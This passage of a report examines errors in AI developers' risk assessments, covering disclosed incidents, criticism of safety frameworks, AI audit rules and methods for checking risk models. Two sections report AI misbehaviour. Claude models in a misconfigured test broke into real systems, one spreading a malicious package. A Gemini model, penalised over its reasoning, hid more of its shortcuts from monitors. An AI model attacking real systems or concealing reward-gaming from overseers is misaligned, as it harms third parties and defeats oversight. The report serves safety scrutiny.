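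A risk report can also be wrong because of a mistake in the training or testing it describes. Developers disclosed two such mistakes between July and October 2026.

#### Anthropic's internet connection

The incidents behind the higher rating began with a configuration mistake. Anthropic uses simulated exercises to test whether its models can break into computers, and it had told the models they had no internet access. In some exercises built by an outside partner, they did have access, and four Claude models broke into real systems. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

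Anthropic discovered this by searching old records. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic searched them only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30.

That search was incomplete. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and tests the search covered, or whether these three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January. Anthropic's September assessment (2026) explains that the first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The company then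 searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Preparing the records for an outside reviewer therefore exposed a gap before the reviewer had examined anything. Counting only the reviewer's findings would leave out this benefit of external review.

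Anthropic also corrected its July statement that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it had relied too heavily on their own statements. It has since asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes.

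#### Google's misplaced penalty

Google described the other mistake in October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Developers often let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and they read this text for signs of bad behaviour. During one training run, Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

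Google itself disclosed the mistake, as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have thought the model was improving. If a safety case had used that count as evidence, its conclusion could have been too optimistic even if all the arithmetic was correct.

#### What the two cases say about frequency

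Both cases show that implementation errors happen at leading developers, but they don't provide an error rate. We don't know how many training runs and tests the companies have checked for similar mistakes, and companies may not disclose all the mistakes they find. It is also unclear how to count errors, because one wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, just as one wrong formula can fill a spreadsheet column. For Anthropic's tests, the count could be seven (the test runs that attacked real systems), four (the incidents those runs belonged to) or one (the partner whose exercises they all used).

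### Do the frameworks create false confidence?

Companies' safety frameworks set out which risks the companies will assess and how they will respond. Critics argue that the detail in these documents makes the conclusions look more certain than they are.

In its August report, Anthropic argues that each of eight pathways to catastrophe is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that these are the dangers Anthropic has thought about and prepared for, so ruling them out reveals little about the ones it has not thought of. The evidence would be better if someone else had chosen the eight after the company had designed its safeguards. He also asks why anyone should trust the company to notice a misbehaving model when it had not noticed that its tests were connected to the internet.

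He also objects to how thresholds are used, because he expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons is an example. Many models already met it on a literal reading, and in May 2026 the company replaced "significantly help" with a narrower test, whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report states that Anthropic's models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A threshold provides less protection if the company can revise it once its models get close, even if the new wording describes the danger better, as Anthropic argues.

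Barrett and colleagues make the more general criticism that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes, however well the model does. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also expect evidence about how an organisation works, such as how it finds and corrects mistakes. The problem with the contractor platforms, for example, was a company setting rather than anything a model did.

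Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers will disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. It therefore prefers written arguments to fixed rules, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether those arguments are good enough. It also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. That is a reason for a company to keep releasing models despite uncertainty, but it doesn't make a risk rating of "very low" more accurate.

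A better defence is that the critics depend on what developers disclose. Mowshowitz wrote that he was grateful for the August report and had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it could have kept secret. If critics punish companies for publishing their mistakes, companies will publish fewer. Barrett and colleagues had the same worry about criticising Google DeepMind, and wrote that the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field.

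Comparative ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's index do little to settle this dispute, because a company can earn credit for having a quantitative threshold even if it miscalculates the estimate it compares with that threshold.

### Proposals for internal audit

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit functions, as banks and listed companies do. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. They can see more than an outside reviewer and can keep checking between releases. Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, which also produced the review of Google DeepMind's case.

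Audits can take place at three levels. A model-level audit examines whether tests of a model's abilities are valid and whether its safeguards work. These audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly. A system-level audit checks whether access controls, logging and monitoring work in everyday use. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and whether warnings reach them. This kind of audit costs less and stays valid for longer.

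A system-level audit seems most likely to have caught Anthropic's missing filters, because an auditor could have sent a forbidden request through a contractor account and checked whether anything blocked or recorded it. A model-level audit would have covered the survey miscount, as it would an error in a risk calculation. But Gomez and colleagues discuss the validity of tests rather than the arithmetic done with the results, so a company could adopt their proposal without asking anyone to redo the calculations.

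They also discuss whether employees or an outside firm should do the work. Employees pose less of a security risk but may be less independent. A compromise is to employ a chief auditor who hires outside specialists when needed. The proposal is untested at AI companies. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any outside check covered whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

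### What the rules require

Several new rules will increase the amount of auditing, although some of them are voluntary.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams | Companies to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, in effect from the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York, plus audits | Every year from 2028 |
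| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | No annual audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| EU code of practice, commitment 8 | Voluntary for developers that sign | A named party assesses risk management and reports to the board | Not required; the assessor can be internal |

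Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the accord's deadlines. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits do not have to start until 2028, and several more generations of models will probably be in use by then. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

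None of these rules appears to require anyone to recalculate a risk estimate. A developer can publish a framework and report its incidents without showing any calculation. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company followed its framework could check that staff completed a risk assessment and the right executive approved it, without checking whether the assessment was correct. Similarly, a review group at JPMorgan approved the value-at-risk model without finding the wrong divisor.

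The accord's minimum standards could change this if they cover how companies check calculations as well as who approves them. But most developers still rate risk in words, so auditors would often have no final figure to recalculate. They could instead recalculate the test scores, survey counts and trends behind the rating, which is where METR found its error.

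## Which audit practices suit AI risk models

Spreadsheet auditors and software companies developed their practices for files much larger than any published AI risk model. The table compares business workbooks, mainly the 50 that Powell and colleagues audited, with the published risk calculations.

| | Business workbooks | Published AI risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 5,400 formulas on average; the median workbook had 1,294, of which 105 to 193 were unique | A handful of equations, which some models repeat for nine or ten types of attack |
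| Inputs | A median of 562 typed-in numbers, mostly without a recorded source | Mostly experts' estimates, plus test results |
| Results | Often hundreds of figures, many in a familiar range, such as a budget | A few estimates of harm, which can change tenfold under different reasonable assumptions |
| Feedback from events | Regular for budgets, weak for one-off decisions | Some for common cybercrime, almost none for catastrophes |
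| Reviewers | Usually the builder, often a colleague too | Other researchers; developers have said little about who checks their own calculations |

The right-hand column covers only what researchers have published. The files that developers use internally could be much larger, or hardly exist.

Panko and Ordway point out that people would notice a large error in a budget but might not notice one in a model of something new, such as buying another company. If the purchase then goes badly, managers can blame unforeseen events. An AI risk model is more like the model of the purchase than the budget.

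### Is a small model easier to check?

A reviewer can read every formula in a small model with 60 unique formulas. Auditors of large workbooks often check only the parts that seem risky, and Panko (2007) argues in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that this misses most errors. Complex formulas are more likely to be wrong, but a workbook probably has tens of ordinary formulas for each complex one, so the ordinary ones contain more errors in total. A full check would include the kind of wrong reference that turned an uplift of $50 million into minus $350 million in the earlier example.

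But the largest errors may lie outside the formulas. If releasing an AI assistant doubles the number of people who attempt an attack, the uplift in the same example is four times too low, even though every formula matches its description. The published estimate of $67.9 billion in added cybercrime has correct arithmetic but depends on percentages that have no source.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a careful calculation that went wrong this way. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

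Both arguments are right, and the time each kind of check takes suggests how to reconcile them. Checking 60 formulas takes hours, so a developer has little excuse for skipping it. Reviewers should spend most of their time checking the inputs and looking for missing pathways to harm, which takes weeks.

The equations are also only the last step of a longer calculation. Their inputs come from test software, logs and surveys, and the mistakes found at Anthropic, such as the miscounted survey answer and the missing filters, were in those earlier steps. If the test software has 10,000 lines of code, one inspector working at the recommended speed would need 100 hours to read it, so a company would still have to choose which parts to inspect.

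### Team inspection

Michael Fagan developed formal code inspection at IBM in the 1970s. A moderator runs the process, and the programmer who wrote the code takes part. The team first meets to go through the code so that every inspector understands what each part is for. The inspectors then look for errors alone and list what they find. Panko recommends inspecting about 100 lines an hour, in sessions of about an hour, because people find far fewer errors when they hurry or get tired. Afterwards the team combines the lists and decides which items are real errors, without discussing how to fix them. The programmer fixes the errors, and somebody checks the fixes.

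Team inspection has the best experimental support. Panko has called it the only remedy for spreadsheet errors that experiments had shown to be fairly effective. The main evidence is his own experiment with students, in which teams of three found 83% of the planted errors. In a similar experiment on software by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of the errors, teams of three found 44%, and the best team found 63%.

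The advice about speed comes from company records rather than experiments. At one company, inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 lines and 0.8% at 750. In other records, teams of three found errors in 1.8% of lines and teams of four in 2.8%. The fourth inspector cannot account for all of that increase, because adding one would raise the rate only to 2.4% even if no two inspectors ever found the same error. Managers may have assigned larger teams, and allowed more time, for code that they expected to be bad. Slower inspection and larger teams plausibly do find more errors, but how many more is uncertain.

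Inspection can also find omissions. A three-person team at the telephone company NYNEX inspected a capital budgeting workbook with 3,856 cells. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) reports that the team found an omission that would have caused an error of more than $1 billion, but Panko and Ordway put the workbook's potential error at several hundred million dollars. The team could question the developer, which probably helped.

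The main drawback of inspection is the time it takes. Aurigemma and Panko report that a commercial spreadsheet inspection takes about 50 hours per person with a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total. Panko wants companies to spend 25% to 40% of development time on testing important spreadsheets, but when he asked developers whether they did, they typically replied that it would be crazy. Inspectors also tend to hate the work.

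#### The cost for a small risk model

Suppose a risk model has 60 unique formulas, and its builder had a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors reduces the error rate to 0.4% per formula, and a team that finds 83% reduces it to 0.17%. Because 1% is at the low end of what experiments have found, the table also shows results for the laboratory average of 3.9%.

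| Review | Chance that an error remains, starting from 1% | Starting from 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 91% |
| One reviewer who finds 60% | 21% | 61% |
| A team that finds 83% | 10% | 33% |

At 100 lines an hour, each inspector could read the 60 formulas in under 40 minutes. That is probably too fast, because a formula can take longer to check than a line of code. In an exercise that Panko and Ordway describe, students needed about 45 minutes for some 20 unique formulas. At their pace, 60 formulas would take two and a quarter hours, spread over three sessions. Including two one-hour meetings, a team of three would spend about 13 person-hours. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months, so a formula inspection would add roughly 2% to the work of a review that size.

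### Rebuilding the model

A second person can rebuild a model from its description and compare the results, instead of reading the original formulas. Lukasik's audit, one of the seven behind the 94% figure, used this method, and Rittweger and Langan report that one of the two models was overstated by 16%. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many errors from risk assessments. However, the direct evidence is limited, because Lukasik examined only two models and nobody appears to have compared rebuilding with team inspection.

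Rebuilding a large workbook can take as much work as building the original, but a model with a few equations might take a programmer a day or two. The second programmer should not see the first one's code, so that they are unlikely to repeat its typing mistakes. Rebuilding can also expose an unclear description of the model. In the earlier example of averaging over delays, one programmer might get a 4% chance of success and another zero, and they would have to work out why.

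But both programmers work from the same description, so a pathway missing from the description will be missing from both versions. AI agents could do the second build cheaply, but in the tests described earlier, seven agents misread one question in the same way. If an agent wrote the first version, a person or a different model should write the second.

A developer can address formulation errors by asking a second group to estimate the same risk with its own model. The sevenfold gap between Anterola and colleagues' two estimates for complex cyberattacks appeared only because they tried a second method. Building a second model takes much more work than writing a second program, because experts may need weeks for each scenario. A developer could reasonably limit this to the one or two scenarios that contribute most to the total.

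### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity test, a tester changes an input and checks how the result changes. This can reveal errors, though Panko is sceptical. The tester has to know what the result should be, and for most spreadsheets nobody does. People also tend to choose inputs that confirm their program works. Such tests found few errors in the 50 audited workbooks, where inputs were hard to identify.

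Risk models avoid some of these problems because their inputs have names and their equations imply what the result should be in special cases. In the faulty program, somebody typed `p_pre`, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, instead of `p_none`, the chance without any assistant. A test that removes the safeguards and assumes the assistant gives no help would miss this error, because the uplift should be zero and the program returns zero. If the tester removes only the safeguards, the uplift should be $500 million minus $100 million, or $400 million, but the program still returns zero, which exposes the error.

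A tester could also make the assistant more dangerous and check that the uplift rises, whereas in the faulty program it falls. These tests take minutes each, but someone has to think of them, and a tester who stopped after the first would have been falsely reassured.

Sensitivity tests are also useful when the program is correct, because they show which estimates deserve the most attention. In the uplift model, doubling either the number of attempts or the damage per attempt doubles the result, so the priority depends on how uncertain each estimate is. If experts agree on the number of attempts to within a factor of two but disagree about the damage by a factor of 50, reviewers should spend their time on the damage. The tests cover only the inputs the model has, and changing one at a time can miss combinations that matter. Using sensitivity tests to direct a review makes sense, but the spreadsheet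 experiments did not measure whether it leads to better estimates.

### Version control and records

Version control means keeping a record of every change to a model, including who made it, when and why. It also helps people avoid using an old copy. None of the spreadsheet experiments measured how many errors it prevents, so the argument for it is based on custom and common sense. Programmers already use it for almost everything they write, so using it for a risk model in code would take almost no extra work.

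Regression testing works well for AI risk models. After changing a model, someone runs it with the old inputs and checks that only the expected results have changed. Panko accepts input tests for this purpose because the earlier version supplies the answers to compare with. A developer that reuses a risk model for every release could run such a test automatically. The test would catch new mistakes but miss any error that was there from the start.

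Automatic checks can also make people careless. In *Auditing spreadsheets*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) showed eight auditors at a large accounting firm a tool that marks risky parts of a workbook in colour. One auditor said that a sheet marked green would be correct. Panko describes an experiment in which students using a grammar checker made more errors than students without one, because they accepted its wrong suggestions.

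For a model built on experts' estimates, a record of the assumptions may be more valuable than a record of the code. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) recommends a log of each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it and why, and who approved it. If Anthropic had kept such a log for its employee survey and shown it to reviewers, they could easily have seen the missing answer.

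People do not always follow audit rules. Rittweger and Langan cite a 1992 survey of 107 managers of company information systems. Only 15% had rules requiring an audit of programs that other employees had built, and managers with audit rules or guidelines reported full compliance just 10% of the time.

### Estimating the errors that remain

A list of errors found does not tell anyone how many are left. The overlap between two separate reviewers' lists, as described earlier, provides an estimate:

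`estimated total = (first list × second list) / errors on both lists`

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain undetected. This adds little work if a company already uses team inspection, because the inspectors already work alone at first and only have to keep their lists separate.

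The estimate can be much too low when some errors are easier to find than others. The earlier section on teams described a mix of errors that would fit the results of Panko's experiment. In that mix, 45% of errors are obvious to everyone, and each reviewer has a 32% chance of finding each of the rest. If a model had 100 errors, two reviewers would each find about 63, and about 51 would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of 78. The reviewers would have found 75 between them, so only three errors would seem to remain, when the true number is 25. A company should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. If it suggests that many errors remain, the model clearly needs another round of review, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few remain.

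The method also needs more errors than a small model is likely to have. A model with 60 formulas and a 1% error rate has an expected 0.6 errors. If both reviewers find the same single error, the formula estimates that none remain, and if they find different errors, it involves dividing by zero. A developer could get a useful estimate by combining results from many models, or from the test software.

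For a single small model, planting errors would work better. If reviewers find six of ten planted errors, they have probably missed a good share of the real ones. The UK's energy department already gives trainees a sabotaged model to practise on, according to the Government Analysis Function. Murray and colleagues similarly falsified three probabilities and asked an expert to review them. However, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and someone must remove them afterwards.

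### What governments and regulators recommend

*The AQuA Book*, government guidance published in 2015 and revised in 2025, combines many of these practices and adds rules about who does the checking. It grew out of the review that followed the West Coast rail failure. It defines four roles: a commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. One person may fill several roles on a quick job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

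The book separates verification, which checks whether the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. A model can pass verification, which includes checking formulas, and still fail validation because of formulation errors.

The amount of checking should depend on the stakes, the complexity and novelty of the method, and how heavily the decision relies on the result. A risk model used to decide whether a company may release a powerful AI system would rank high on all of these, and the book suggests external review for complex, risky analysis. If analysts lack time for proper checks, they should say so and list the known limitations. Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. If AI companies did the same, outsiders would at least know which important models exist.

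The book does not report how many errors its rules have prevented, but they do not prevent all of them. The Department for Education's quality checks missed an error in its calculation of school funding for 2024–25. The department then commissioned an independent review, which praised the staff for taking responsibility, and published the findings.

American bank regulators give similar advice in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies in April 2026. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get it changed. JPMorgan's reviewers seem to have lacked at least some of that independence when a trader pressed them to finish. The guidance that this document replaced was already nine months old by then, so guidance alone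 is not enough to make reviewers independent.

Under the guidance for banks, a bank should check that a model's design is sound, compare its results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The design check should normally come before the model is used, but a bank with an urgent business need can use the model first if it takes extra care. An AI company facing a release date might claim the same exception for every release.

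The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. It excludes generative AI and simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. An AI company that used its definitions would probably have to validate a Monte Carlo simulation of cyberattacks, but might exempt a short multiplication that mattered just as much. AI developers also have legal audit duties, but none appears to require anyone to recalculate a risk estimate.

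Comparing predictions with events is the hardest audit practice to apply. According to the Federal Reserve, such comparisons are a way to assess the expert judgement in a model, but a developer cannot wait for catastrophes to test its experts. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model also predicts smaller, more common harms correctly. For example, a developer could predict how many users will try to get past its safeguards each month and how long they will take, then check its logs. Accurate predictions would support those inputs, but not the estimates of how much damage a successful attack would do.

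### How low an estimate can a calculation support?

Even after a thorough review, an argument that a risk is tiny may be wrong. Ord and colleagues show that this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A report estimates P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is:

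`P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)`

Suppose a developer estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million. Lowering the developer's estimate to zero would only reduce the total to ten in a million, while halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to six.

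A flaw rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. Longer arguments have more chances to go wrong. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. A related safety argument had a flaw that went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. The corrected risk estimate was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real.

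Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those in the underlying theory, the model and the calculation, a distinction that matters for deciding what to review. After a team inspection, the 60-formula model still had a 10% chance of containing an error. If such an error typically means the true risk is ten times the estimate of one in a million, including that possibility raises the total only to 1.9 in a million. A fundamental flaw is 100 times less likely in this example, yet it adds ten in a million, because the estimate then gives no information about the true risk. When an estimate is very low, a rare mistake in formulation can therefore matter more than the more common cell errors.

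When a risk estimate is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, even if a flaw made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues say their argument does not forbid actions like dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove safe, because with no plausible way for a pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems just as dangerous. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If their method raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, then even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

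A more serious difficulty, which Ord and colleagues admit, is that nobody knows how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. If that risk were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total in the example would be 1.1 in a million instead of 11. The formula is therefore better for testing whether someone can justify a very low estimate than for producing a new one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses it this way, arguing that courts should not rely on very low risk figures without asking how likely the figures are to be wrong.

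The test is demanding for the example limit that Buhl and colleagues give, a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. If the risk given a flaw were 1%, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 100,000. None of the practices described here has come close to demonstrating so low a chance, so a developer would need several independent arguments. Physicists made such arguments in response to fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. First, they argued that such black holes would evaporate. Second, if some did not, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those from the collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Current physics suggests they could not. Third, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have if stable black holes could quickly consume the Earth.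 For an AI system, weak abilities, strong safeguards and close monitoring could provide partly separate arguments, although one bad assumption about the system might undermine all three.

The chance of a flawed argument doesn't matter much when the estimated risk is high. If a sound argument puts the risk at 10%, a 0.1% chance of a flaw changes the total by less than 0.01 percentage points in the example. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The formula is therefore mainly useful for checking developers' claims that a risk is extremely low. Developers who report a substantial risk would gain more from improving their inputs.
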